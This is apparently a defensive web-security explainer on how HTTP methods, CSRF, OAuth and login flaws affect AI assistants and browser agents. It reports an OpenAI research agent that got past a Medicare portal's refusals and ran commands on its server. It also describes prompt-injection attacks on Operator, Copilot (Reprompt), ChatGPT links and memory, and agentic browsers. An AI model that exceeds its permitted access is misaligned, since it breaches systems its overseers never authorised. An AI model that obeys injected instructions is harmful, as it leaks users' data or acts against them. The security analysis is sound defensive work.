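With the second version, neither a prefetching browser nor a GET-only tool can cancel an order. Developers also need to check code that accepts a value from either the address or a submitted form. PHP's `$_REQUEST` variable, for example, normally contains values from both. A page that uses it to choose an action may perform that action on a GET request, even though the site's own form sends a POST.

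Some changes, such as confirming an email address, have to begin with a link. The Linux Documentation Project recommends responding to the GET request with a form that asks the user to confirm, and making the change only when the user submits it. This adds a click for the user. The server requires the form, unlike the confirmation box in the Backpack case, so a program can't skip it by fetching the link. But an agent that can submit forms could still complete it. Requiring POST also doesn't by itself prove that the user intended the request, because browsers attach login cookies to POST requests too.

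Internal pages need their own login. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian advise against relying on network position to protect administrative pages. In TicketOracle, the deletion page was unreachable from outside the network, but the assistant's tool could reach it because it ran inside.

The developer of the tool can go further and take the choice of address away from the model. The shop could replace `fetch_page` with a function that accepts an order number and builds the courier's address itself:

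```python
def track_parcel(order_id, customer):
    order = find_order(order_id, owner=customer)
    site = COURIER_SITES[order.courier]
    return fetch(site + "/track/" + quote(order.tracking_number, safe=""))
```

The model can now influence only the order number, and the first line limits it to the customer's own orders. The courier's site comes from a fixed list. The `quote` function encodes the tracking number so it can't change the rest of the address. Even if the model follows an instruction in a courier's note, it has no argument where it could put an attacker's address or a phone number.

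A general research assistant can't be limited to a list of approved pages, because it has to open pages that nobody chose in advance. It has to check each address instead, and these checks are easy to get wrong. The same IP address can be written in several forms, and an ordinary-looking domain name can point to an internal machine. The program should convert the address to a standard form, look up the IP address it leads to and reject loopback and private addresses. It should then connect to the IP address it checked, because a second lookup could return a different one. It also has to repeat the check for every redirect.

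Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend a firewall that allows connections only to approved addresses. The same limit suits a container for generated code. Even if the developer forgets to check a redirect, the firewall will block a connection to the warehouse system or the cloud metadata service. It won't block a dangerous page on an approved server, and it may not cover connections that a server makes to itself, as in TicketOracle.

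These controls on the shop's server don't affect images in a reply, because the customer's browser requests them. The application can block outside images or allow them only from a short list of domains. After EchoLeak, a developer who uses such a list should also check that no domain on it will fetch other addresses on request.

### The QUERY method

A complicated search sent by GET may make the address too long, and the address is likely to end up in logs and bookmarks. The search can be sent by POST instead, but then nothing shows that the request only reads data. A developer who restricts a tool to GET also blocks searches on services that accept them only by POST.

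In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the HTTP standard, published a method intended to fill this gap. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines QUERY as a request that has a body, like POST, but is safe, like GET. It is also idempotent, so a client can repeat the request after a lost connection without causing further changes. InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026) describes QUERY as the first new standard HTTP method since PATCH in 2010.

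| | GET | QUERY | POST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe under the standard | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Safe to repeat | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Usual place for search terms | Address | Body | Body |

QUERY would let a developer allow an AI tool to make complicated searches without allowing it to use POST. It would also keep a customer's details out of the address when the assistant searches a legitimate service, so fewer intermediaries would log them. Reschke and colleagues add that if a server creates an address for the results, that address should not contain sensitive parts of the search.

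QUERY doesn't protect against a malicious server, which receives the body as well as the address. Moving data from the address to the body could even defeat a control that inspects only addresses, such as a check against an index of public pages. "Safe" means the same for QUERY as for GET, so a developer could still write a server that deletes records in response to QUERY, just as developers wrote delete links in 2005. Developers may be less tempted to misuse QUERY, though, because an ordinary link can't send it.

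QUERY is a Proposed Standard, the first level on the internet standards track. Linuxiac's *IETF Standardizes HTTP QUERY as Proposed Standard* cautions that its use still depends on support in web servers, frameworks and proxies. Until a service supports it, an assistant that needs a complicated search will have to use GET or POST. A developer who allows POST will need another way to separate searches from changes, such as a list of permitted addresses or a read-only account.

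## Login and session flaws that let a link act for the user

Before a server cancels an order or deletes a page, it should check that the sender of the request is allowed to do so. Some servers rely on a check that visitors can bypass, or sign every visitor in as a guest. Others accept a secret in the URL, or a session cookie that the browser attaches automatically. A cookie can also belong to the wrong account. As a result, a person, a crawler or a model may change something just by opening a link, even on a site that appears to require a login.

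### Login checks that run in the browser

In March 2006 The Daily WTF, a website that collects programmers' stories about bad software, published *The Spider of Doom*. In the story, a company had built a government website whose staff could edit pages online. A few days after the launch, all the content disappeared. The logs showed that an outside computer had deleted it page by page. That computer was Google's crawler, which follows links to index the web.

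An employee had copied text from one page to another and accidentally included an "edit" link. The crawler followed that link and then the delete links it led to. The site relied on the visitor's browser to enforce its login. It turned away visitors who had a cookie marking them as not logged in, and a script redirected them to the login page. The crawler kept no cookies and ran no scripts, so neither measure affected it. The story has not been independently confirmed, but the mechanism requires nothing unusual.

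The Backpack deletions of 2005 had a different cause, because Google's accelerator was using a customer's valid login, whereas the crawler had no login. A model's page-fetching tool often resembles the crawler, since it may read a page's HTML without keeping cookies or running scripts. A developer who tests a site only in an ordinary browser would not notice that its login check fails when cookies or scripts are missing.

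The fix is to check the login on the server, in the code that makes the change, and to refuse if the proof is missing:

```python
@app.route("/pages/<page_id>/delete", methods=["POST"])
def delete_page(page_id):
    user = user_from_session(request)
    if user is None or not user.can_edit(page_id):
        abort(403)
    remove_page(page_id)
```

A visitor without a cookie has no session here, so the server returns an error. Scripts in the page can still hide the delete button from people who can't use it, but only as a convenience.

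### Guest access and the Medicare statistics portal

A server can also deliberately offer guest access, which opens a session for any visitor without a password. This suits a site that publishes statistics. The risk depends on what a guest can make the server do.

In September 2026 the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's account, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent was an experimental internal model without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It was supposed to use published figures to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to the early morning of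 19 June, Australian time, after the agent had failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had refused the agent but the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, compared the agent's actions to scaling a fence but called the impact relatively minor. The portal holds aggregate figures, and the government did not believe the agent had reached anyone's personal records.

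Martin questioned this account on 25 September, after examining archived copies of the portal's code. The portal had required no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also turned on guest access. A script then directed anyone using the public statistics service to the guest endpoint, a server address that required no credentials. The same script listed internal file names. The government had also said that the agent wrote files to the server, but since at least 2018 the portal had saved a temporary image for every chart a visitor requested. A former head of Britain's NCSC told Martin it was unclear whether the incident was a hack in the normal sense.

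OpenAI's email reporting the incident, which ABC News later obtained, describes a server flaw that the model had discovered. According to the extract in Information Age, the server would execute commands sent through the public reporting page without requiring an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November show that Services Australia, which runs the portal, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

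The guest endpoint may explain why the agent needed no password, but guests were supposed to request reports, not run instructions on the server. The test file that the model created and read back also differs from a chart image. The evidence therefore points to a real flaw in the server, which anyone could reach through the guest endpoint. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate what its own model had done. However, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote, so outsiders could not check which requests the server had refused or exactly how the agent got past the refusals.

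OpenAI's own statements also differ. In its email, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while its later statement, relayed by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The later statement presumably reflects a longer investigation, but it doesn't explain the change.

Two other Australian cases involved credentials that sites had exposed. The crime statistics bureau of New South Wales has a public mapping tool that gives visitors' browsers credentials for requesting data. When an OpenAI model used the tool, the system also returned configuration details and operational logs. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key to a health reporting system and used it to retrieve settings and survey statistics. A key that is the same for every visitor works much like guest access because it doesn't identify who is making the request. The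 server has to limit what the key can retrieve, whatever the public page normally requests.

In November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of the government's rapid review, including mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by AI models, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. He also announced an AI regulator that could impose penalties. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes the access as legal under current law and reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The legal question therefore remains untested.

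OpenAI identified the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, and it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security team did not look at the email until almost 36 hours later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company's response had not been good enough (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026)). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the access.

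The remedy for a portal like this is a guest account that can run only the public reports, with a permission check on the server for every other function. The server must also keep the values visitors submit separate from its own commands, as a prepared statement does for a database. The minister responsible for Services Australia asked for the data to move to data.gov.au, the government's current platform for open data. OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and now supplies stored copies of web pages, so an agent reading them cannot run a command on the original server.

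### One-time links

Some links contain a secret that authorises the request. A shop might email a customer a link ending in a long random string, and the server treats whoever opens it as the owner of that email address. Sites use such links to log people in without a password, reset passwords and confirm new email addresses. A string with 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, so nobody will guess it. But the server can't distinguish a customer opening the link from a program doing so.

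Programs often open links first. Many companies scan incoming email by fetching the pages it links to, and chat applications fetch links to build previews. An assistant that summarises a mailbox may do the same if it has a page-fetching tool. The effect depends on what the site does when it receives the GET request:

| Link in the email | Possible result if a program opens it first |
|---|---|
| Log in | The link is used up and the customer can't log in |
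| Reset a password | The link is used up, though the old password still works |
| Confirm an email address | The site treats the address as confirmed |
| Unsubscribe | The reader stops receiving the newsletter |

A false confirmation can help an attacker, while a used-up link is mostly a nuisance. Suppose an attacker opens an account at the shop using another person's email address. The shop sends a confirmation link to the address's real owner, whose email scanner opens it. The attacker now has an account with someone else's address marked as confirmed, and other parts of the shop may rely on that confirmation.

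Mail software sometimes fetches the web addresses in a message's headers and unsubscribes people by accident. This happened often enough to prompt a new email standard, RFC 8058 (Levine and Herkula, 2017). In its one-click method, the mail program sends a POST request after the reader asks to unsubscribe. The request must not include cookies, so the web address has to contain a value that is hard to forge.

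A scanner can also reveal the secret in a link. In 2022 Positive Security, a German security company, found password reset links and shared documents among the public results of urlscan.io, a service that visits web addresses and reports on them. Some companies' security software had been submitting links from employees' email without marking the scans as private. An attacker could request a password reset for one of those employees and look for the new link in the public results. AI agents create a similar risk when they route requests through such services, as the agents in Transluce's records did with urlquery.net, because the service may publish any secret the address contains.

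As with other changes that begin with a link, the main fix is a confirmation form. The server uses up the secret only when the user submits it:

```python
@app.get("/confirm/<token>")
def show_confirmation(token):
    return render_template("confirm.html", token=token)

@app.post("/confirm/<token>")
def confirm(token):
    use_once(token)        # fails if the token is unknown, expired or already used
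    return "Your address is confirmed."
```

The page should not submit the form by script, because some scanners run scripts. A short expiry time limits how long a leaked link is useful. For logins, the site can also set a cookie when the user asks for the link and accept the link only from a browser that has the same cookie. This prevents a scanner or a thief from logging in with the link, but a customer who requests it on a laptop can't use it on a phone.

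### Cross-site request forgery

With cookies, the secret is not in the link, but the browser supplies it automatically. Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) exploits this. Suppose a customer of the shop visits a malicious website while still logged in:

1. The customer logs in to the shop, and the browser stores the shop's session cookie.
2. The customer opens the attacker's page in another tab.
3. That page contains a hidden form addressed to the shop, already filled in with a new delivery address, and a script that submits it.
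4. The browser sends the form to the shop. If its cookie rules allow, it attaches the shop's cookie, because the request is going to the shop.
5. The shop finds a valid session and changes the customer's delivery address.

The attacker never learns the cookie's value. A browser rule called the same-origin policy also stops the attacker's page from reading the shop's response, so attackers use CSRF mainly to make changes rather than to read data. The browser is a confused deputy because it uses the customer's authority on behalf of a page that has none.

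An ownership check doesn't help when a forged request cancels one of the customer's own orders. The check correctly shows that the order belongs to the person logged in, but not whether that person wanted to cancel it.

William Zeller and Edward Felten of Princeton University found the flaw on several large websites, including YouTube and the New York Times, and reported it in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (2008). At the bank ING Direct, forged requests could open an additional account in a customer's name and transfer the customer's money to the attacker. On an AI assistant's site, a forged request may instead write to the assistant's memory.

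If the server changes something in response to a GET request, an attacker can trigger the change with a link instead of a form. An image whose address is the shop's cancellation route also works, because the browser must request the address before it can check what the address returns. The request can therefore come from an ordinary-looking address in a forum post, an email or a model's reply.

### SameSite cookies

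A site can tell the browser when to attach a cookie by giving it a SameSite setting of None, Lax or Strict. The setting matters when one site causes a request to another:

| Request from another site | None | Lax | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET, when the user follows a link | Sent | Sent | Not sent |
| GET, when the page loads an image | Sent | Not sent | Not sent |
| POST, when the page submits a form | Sent | Not sent | Not sent |

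Browsers that block cookies from third parties may also withhold a None cookie when a page loads an image from another site.

Lax stops the forged form described above. But the browser still sends the cookie when a link from another site opens a page of the shop in the main window, so that a customer who follows a link from a search engine arrives logged in. This exception relies on the HTTP rule that GET requests should only retrieve data. If the shop cancels orders on GET, a link on the attacker's page will cancel an order. A script on that page can also open the link without a click.

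Strict closes this gap, but the customer then appears to be logged out after following a link from an email. Some sites therefore use two cookies, a Lax one to recognise the customer and a Strict one that the server requires before it changes anything.

In 2020 Chrome began treating cookies without a SameSite setting as Lax, which protected many old sites whose developers had never dealt with CSRF. During such a cookie's first two minutes, Chrome still sends it with a form submitted from another site, because some login and payment systems depended on this. Not all browsers have adopted the same default, so developers should choose a setting explicitly.

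A browser normally treats `blog.shop.example` and `pay.shop.example` as one site, so an attacker who controls a page on the blog can send forms to the payment system with even a Strict cookie attached. The Strict setting also withholds cookies only when another site starts the request. When a user types an address, or a program controlling the browser opens one directly, the browser sends Strict cookies. The setting therefore doesn't protect a browser agent that directly opens an address from a malicious email.

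### Anti-CSRF tokens and origin headers

An anti-CSRF token is a random value that the server links to the user's session and puts in its own forms:

```html
<form method="post" action="/orders/48213/cancel">
  <input type="hidden" name="csrf_token" value="(random value)">
  <button>Cancel order</button>
</form>
```

When the form comes back, the server compares the token with the one it stored and rejects the request if they differ. The attacker's page can send a form to the shop, but the same-origin policy prevents it from reading the shop's page to find the token. The browser doesn't attach the token automatically, as it does with a cookie.

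The protection fails if the server checks the token only when one is present, or accepts a token issued to another user. Cross-site scripting also defeats it, because a script injected into the shop's own page can read the token. A browser agent loads the real page and presses the button without needing to read the token, since the browser submits it with the rest of the form. The token shows that the request came from a form the shop issued for this session, but an attacker's text may have led the agent to press the button.

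Alternatively, the server can check where the request started, using information the browser sends. Adam Barth, Collin Jackson and John Mitchell of Stanford University studied this defense in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (2008). Browsers already sent a Referer header containing the address of the previous page, but privacy software and company networks often removed it. The researchers measured how often this happened across about 284,000 views of online advertisements. Over encrypted connections, where networks can't easily alter a request, the header was missing in about 0.2% of cases or fewer. A site could therefore require it for encrypted logins without excluding many users. For general use, the researchers proposed an Origin header that contains only the site's scheme, name and port, so it reveals less about what the user was reading.

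Browsers now send the `Origin` header with POST requests. They also send `Sec-Fetch-Site`, which indicates whether a request came from the same origin, another part of the same site or a different site. Scripts in a page can't change either header, so a server can use them to reject requests from other origins that would change data, without putting tokens in its forms. Version 1.25 of the Go programming language, released in 2025, includes such a check in its standard library.

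Programs outside a browser can set these headers to any value, so the headers can't replace a login. The defence against CSRF still works, because such programs don't have the victim's cookies.

### Routes that accept GET where POST was meant

Most frameworks apply their CSRF protection only to methods meant to change something. Django, a Python framework, doesn't require a token on GET requests, and Go's new check lets them all through, because blocking cross-site GET requests would break every ordinary link from another site. But if a route meant for POST also accepts GET, an attacker can replace the form with a link. The browser then sends the Lax cookie, and the framework doesn't check for a token.

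Developers often open this gap without noticing. In early versions of Ruby on Rails, a widely used web framework, the `match` command created a route that accepted every HTTP method by default. Since version 4, released in 2013, Rails has required developers to name the methods that such a route accepts. Some frameworks also let a form field named `_method` override the real method, because plain HTML forms can send only GET and POST. If a framework accepts that field in an address, a link can reach code that the developer reserved for POST.

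GitHub had a subtler version of the flaw, which Teddy Katz described in *Bypassing GitHub's OAuth flow* (2019). When an outside application requested access to a user's account, GitHub showed the user a page with an "Authorize" button. The same code displayed the page and handled the button press. It displayed the page for a GET request and treated any other request as a press of the button.

HTTP has another safe method, HEAD, which returns the headers of a GET response without the page. Rails sent HEAD requests to the code for GET requests and didn't require a token because HEAD is safe. GitHub's code then granted the access because the method was not GET. A malicious page could make a visitor's browser send this request, giving the attacker's application access to the visitor's private repositories. GitHub fixed the flaw and paid Katz $25,000.

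The fix is to write separate code for showing a page and for making the change, and to name the one method each accepts. Developers should also test how a route handles methods it isn't supposed to accept, since testing only GET and POST would have missed GitHub's flaw.

### Login CSRF

Barth, Jackson and Mitchell also described a form of CSRF in which the victim doesn't need to be logged in. The attacker creates a page that submits the shop's login form with the attacker's own name and password. The visitor's browser receives a valid session cookie for the attacker's account, and the visitor then uses that account without realising it.

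Whatever the visitor enters goes to the attacker. In one of the paper's examples, a search engine records the visitor's searches in the attacker's history, where the attacker can read them. In another, a customer chooses to pay a dishonest merchant through PayPal. The merchant's page silently logs the customer in to the merchant's PayPal account, and the customer adds a credit card to it. A browser agent that files a receipt or saves an address would also put it in the attacker's account, unless it checked the account name first.

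Developers tend to leave login forms unprotected because the visitor has no session yet, so there seems to be nothing to steal. A site can protect the form by opening a temporary session when the login page loads, putting a token linked to that session in the form, and starting a new session after the login succeeds. Checking the Origin header also works. Setting SameSite on the session cookie doesn't, because the attack doesn't depend on the browser sending an existing cookie.

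A one-time login link can have the same effect if the attacker requests one for their own account, sends it to the victim, and the victim opens it. Accepting the link only in the browser that requested it prevents this as well.

### The OAuth state value

OAuth is a protocol that lets one application use a person's account at another service without learning the password. Suppose an AI assistant offers to connect to a user's file storage. The assistant's site sends the browser to the storage service, where the user logs in and approves the connection. The service sends the browser back to the assistant's site, at an address containing a short-lived code. The assistant's server exchanges the code for an access token, which it uses to reach the files. The token's scopes determine what it permits.

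The redirect back to the assistant is a GET request that changes state by connecting an account. An attacker can start the process with their own storage account, stop before the last step and send the unused redirect URL to a victim. If the victim opens it while logged in to the assistant, the assistant connects the attacker's storage to the victim's account. Documents the victim then asks the assistant to save will go to the attacker. The flaw is worse on sites that let people log in through a connected account, because the attacker can then log in as the victim.

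Lax cookies offer no protection, because the genuine return from the storage service is also a GET navigation from another site. The assistant needs the cookie then to identify the returning user.

OAuth therefore provides a value called `state`. The application creates a random value at the start, stores it in the user's session and includes it in the request to the service. The service returns it along with the code, and the application accepts the code only if the value matches the session:

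```python
expected = session.pop("oauth_state", None)
received = request.args.get("state", "")
if expected is None or not compare_digest(expected, received):
    abort(400)
```

The attacker's link fails because the victim's session contains no matching value. The first condition rejects a session with no stored value, because `compare_digest` can't compare a missing value with text. The check gives no protection if the application uses the same `state` for everyone, because the attacker can copy it. Current OAuth guidance, RFC 9700 (2025), also allows PKCE for this purpose if the application has first made sure that the service supports it. With PKCE, the service ties the authorization code to a secret that the application created at the start.

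In March 2024, Salt Labs, the research team of the company Salt Security, reported this flaw in ChatGPT's plugins, an early way of connecting the chatbot to other services. When a user installed a plugin, the plugin's website approved the installation and sent the browser back to ChatGPT with a code. ChatGPT did not check that the user who returned with the code had started the installation. An attacker could send a victim a link containing the attacker's own code, and opening it installed the attacker's plugin on the victim's account. The plugin could then receive private information from the victim's conversations.

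Salt Labs found two other flaws in plugins from outside developers. AskTheCode, which connected ChatGPT to GitHub, used a login service called PluginLab. The service issued a code for whichever user the request named, without checking who had sent the request. The user's identifier was a hash of their email address, so anyone who knew the address could calculate it. An attacker could obtain a code for the victim, enter it in ChatGPT and read the victim's private repositories without sending the victim a link. The fix is to take the user's identity from the login session, as the shop does with `customer_id`.

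Several other plugins, including one for drawing charts, did not check the return address in an OAuth request. An attacker could send a victim a link that named the attacker's site as the return address, and the victim's authorization code would be sent there. A `state` value doesn't prevent this theft, because the code never reaches the application that would check the value. The service has to reject any return address that doesn't exactly match one the developer registered.

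The companies fixed the flaws before Salt Labs published them, and OpenAI retired plugins in April 2024.

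## Browser agents and assistants inside logged-in sessions

A browser agent is a model that operates a web browser for its user. A program gives the model the current page as text or a screenshot, and the model chooses the next action, such as clicking, typing or opening an address. The program carries out the action and repeats the process until the task is finished. OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are complete browsers with an agent built in, while Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension.

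The agent usually works in the user's own browser, which holds session cookies for every site the user is logged in to. The shop's assistant could call only the functions its developer had written, but a browser agent can press almost any button the user can, on any site.

### Reading one site and acting on another

The same-origin policy stops a script from one origin (a combination of scheme, host and port) from reading another origin's pages. Chrome has also run different sites in separate processes since 2018, a measure called site isolation.

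These barriers don't stop an agent, because its job includes reading one site and acting on another. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another, and asks for an email summarising the article. The agent has to carry text from the article to Gmail, and instructions hidden in the article can reach Gmail the same way.

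Suppose a customer of the shop asks a browser agent to summarise kettle reviews on another website, and one review contains an attacker's instructions. If the agent follows them, it can change the customer's delivery address:

1. The agent opens the shop's account page. The browser attaches the session cookie, even a Strict one, because the agent opened the address directly.
2. The shop returns the page, which includes the address form and a valid anti-CSRF token.
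3. The agent types the attacker's address into the form and presses "Save".
4. The browser submits the form, and the shop changes the address.

The defences against CSRF would have stopped a forged form, but they don't stop the agent:

| Defence | Forged form on the attacker's page | Agent using the shop's page |
|---|---|---|
| SameSite cookie, Lax or Strict | Browser withholds the cookie | Browser sends the cookie |
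| Anti-CSRF token | Missing or wrong | Correct |
| Origin header | Names the attacker's site | Names the shop |

The shop receives the same request as if the customer had typed the new address by hand. It could ask for the password again before changing the address, which would stop an agent that doesn't have the password, unless the browser fills it in automatically.

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) analyse a real attack on OpenAI's Operator, an earlier browser agent, in *CELLMATE*. A user asked Operator to investigate an issue in a public GitHub repository, where an attacker could post any text. The issue contained instructions to find the user's private email address on Hacker News, a discussion site where the user was logged in, and send it to the attacker's site.

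Forbidding the agent to open Hacker News would not reliably keep it off the site, because there are too many routes to a page for a developer to list and block them all. When Meng and colleagues tried this kind of restriction on another agent, browser-use, it searched for the forbidden site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

### Trail of Bits' trust zones

In January 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published attacks on several agentic browsers. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* doesn't name the products, because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. It divides the system into four trust zones: the agent's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, the sites the user visits, and the rest of the internet. Data can cross between them in four risky ways:

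| Name | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the internet into the conversation | The agent reads a PDF containing instructions |
| CTX_IN | From the user's sites into the conversation | The agent reads an account page |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the conversation into the user's sites or browser records | The agent logs the user in somewhere |
| CTX_OUT | From the conversation to the internet | The agent opens an address containing the user's name |

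Injection alone made an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. Injection combined with an outgoing request leaked the conversation. When the agent could also read the user's accounts, an attacker's page could obtain private data from another site, because the browsers reused the user's cookies for the agent's requests. This goes further than ordinary cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which the attacker can't read the response, because the agent can read it and pass it on.

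One attack used a one-time login link to carry out login CSRF. The user asked the agent to summarize a page, and the agent opened the link on that page, which silently logged the user in to the attacker's account.

Limiting the addresses an agent could open didn't always prevent leaks. The testers put data into an invented subdomain of a permitted site, and the DNS lookup exposed it to anyone watching unencrypted network traffic. In another test, the agent searched for nearby restaurants and inferred the user's city from the personalised results. An attacker could also place the injection in an Instagram direct message instead of on a separate website. When the user asked for a summary, the message led the agent to leak contact names or parts of other messages.

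Trail of Bits shows that these attacks are possible but gives no success rates. It also doesn't name the products, so outsiders can't check which browsers have since improved.

### Forged messages inside the browser

Lee and colleagues, a team led from KAIST in South Korea, studied how the page and the agent communicate within the browser. They examined two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven extensions, including Nanobrowser and Sider. In these products, trusted processes receive the user's prompts and contact the model. They exchange messages with separate processes, called renderers, that display web pages.

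In the main attack, a malicious page exploited a memory error to take control of its own renderer. In an ordinary browser, the attacker would usually need a second flaw to reach other sites. Here, the renderer could send a prompt to the agent's trusted process, which treated it as the user's request because it didn't check the sender.

Eight of the nine products accepted forged prompts. Three of them, Nanobrowser, Eko and BrowserOS, could then click and type on other sites. In one demonstration, BrowserOS opened a test copy of a conference submission site, read a paper and sent its abstract to the attacker. WebPilot, which only summarises pages, did not accept forged prompts, but the attacker could still read its stored API key and chat history.

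An attacker must first take over a renderer, which is difficult. The researchers did it using known flaws in an old version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome and many others are based. However, from 2023 to 2025, new flaws that allowed code execution in a Chrome renderer were published at least once every two months on average. Trail of Bits also found that many agentic browsers were weeks or months behind on Chromium's security patches.

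The remedy is for the trusted process to accept prompts only from the agent's own panel. The browser already labels each message with its origin, and a compromised renderer can't change that label. BrowserOS fixed the reported flaws, but then moved its prompt handling to an MCP server on the user's computer, which receives prompts as web requests. Lee and colleagues confirmed that an attacker's ordinary web page could forge those requests without exploiting a memory error. The other vendors had not responded when the paper went to press.

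Some commercial browsers check where a command comes from but trust every page on their maker's website. Varonis' *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers* (2026) explains that pages on Perplexity's approved domains can send commands directly to Comet's agent extension. A cross-site scripting flaw on one of those domains could therefore give an attacker the agent's powers over the whole browser. Varonis' researchers simulated this kind of attack in Microsoft Edge by impersonating the Copilot domain, and captured the contents of a private GitHub repository that the user was viewing. The simulation doesn't show that Microsoft's real site had such a flaw. Brave's assistant, Leo, loads its interface from the browser's own files, which blocks this attack, but Leo also had no agent tools to hijack.

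### Measured injection attacks and a second model

Lee and colleagues also measured ordinary prompt injection, which needs no flaw in the browser's code. They gave BrowserOS and Nanobrowser 100 tasks on test websites and planted instructions to open an unrelated address. As a defence, they then stopped sending page content to the agent's planner, which decides on the general steps, and had a second model compare every proposed action with the plan and the user's request.

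| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS | 89% → 0% | 20% → 14% |
| Nanobrowser | 52% → 0% | 27% → 29% |

For BrowserOS, withholding page content from the planner prevented 85 of the 100 attacks, and the second model blocked the other 15. The planner in Nanobrowser already worked without the current page's content, so all of Nanobrowser's improvement came from the second model.

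The researchers call the loss of performance marginal, but BrowserOS completed 14 of the 100 tasks, down from 20. With so few tasks, some of that drop could be chance. One likely cause is that a planner that cannot see the page has to guess. When asked to open a trending post, it chose the first post because it could not see that the page was sorted by popularity.

The zero should also be treated with caution, because the researchers adapted the attacks to the agents' original defences but not to the new one. Each attack required only a single action, and longer attacks had consistently failed in the researchers' trials, so the 89% doesn't measure how often an injection could complete all the steps of the address change.

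Meng and colleagues found much lower success rates when they repeated the WASP benchmark, where an attack has to reach its final goal to count as a success. Fewer than 17% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7% against each of the other models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. WASP's attacks are fixed and those models are old, so these figures are weak evidence about a persistent attacker or a current agent.

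### Links that carry a prompt

Many AI assistants' websites accept a prompt in the URL, usually after `?q=`, as search engines do with queries. This is convenient for bookmarks and shortcuts. But if the page submits the prompt as soon as it opens, anyone who gets a logged-in user to click a link can give the assistant instructions in that user's name.

SameSite=Lax cookies and anti-CSRF tokens don't prevent this attack, because the user follows an ordinary link and the assistant's own page submits the prompt. The prompt also appears to come directly from the user, so a model trained to distrust web pages may be less likely to reject it.

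*OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes this flaw in ChatGPT. Tenable reported it on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI released a fix to all users by the end of the month. On 6 May, Tenable found the problem remained. OpenAI replied on 11 July that it had improved its link checks and added protection against automatic submission based on the `Sec-Fetch-Site` header, which indicates whether another site initiated the request.

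In November, Tenable's *HackedGPT* listed the link among seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques. It said OpenAI had fixed some of them and several still worked on GPT-5, but it did not say whether the link still worked. The advisory gives the July change as the solution.

Varonis found a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Personal and described it in *Reprompt* (2026). One click on a genuine Microsoft link started a prompt in the user's session. Copilot removed private information from an address before fetching it, but only on the first request, so Varonis got past this safeguard by having Copilot repeat each action. The attacker's server could then answer each request with a new instruction, asking in turn for the user's location, personal details and last conversation. The exchange continued even after the user closed the chat.

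A filter that checked only the prompt in the link would have missed those later instructions. According to BeyondMachines, Microsoft received the report on 31 August 2025 and patched the flaw on 13 January 2026. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. The flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version.

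An unintended command can do more harm when the assistant can control the browser. Olejnik's *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers* describes a link with a prompt requesting material from Comet's earlier tasks or connected services, such as email drafts and meeting details. By the time of Varonis's April 2026 comparison, Comet switched off its agent tools whenever a prompt arrived through a link, and Varonis could not trigger them in testing. Comet still runs the prompt but can only answer it, so a legitimate shortcut can't start a browser task either.

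Olejnik also describes a variant against Atlas, whose address bar accepts both web addresses and prompts. An attacker gives the user a malformed address that contains instructions. When the user pastes it, Atlas can't open it as an address, so it treats the text as a prompt from the user. A check on which site the link came from wouldn't catch this, because the user entered the text. The browser could instead reject malformed addresses, or ask the user before treating them as prompts.

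### Forged requests that write to memory

ChatGPT can save notes about a user, such as preferences and current projects, and add them to the model's input in later conversations. In October 2025 LayerX, a browser security company, reported that an attacker could write to this memory through cross-site request forgery (CSRF) when a logged-in user opened a malicious page. The forged request stored hidden instructions, which affected later conversations on all the user's devices.

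In LayerX's demonstration, a user asked ChatGPT to write a program, and the poisoned memory led it to include code that downloaded something from the attacker's server. LayerX describes the result as remote code execution, but in this example the user still had to run the program. The flaw affected ChatGPT in any browser. LayerX considered Atlas users more exposed because they are logged in to ChatGPT by default and because Atlas stopped only 6 of the 103 malicious pages in LayerX's test, while Chrome stopped 47% and Edge 53%.

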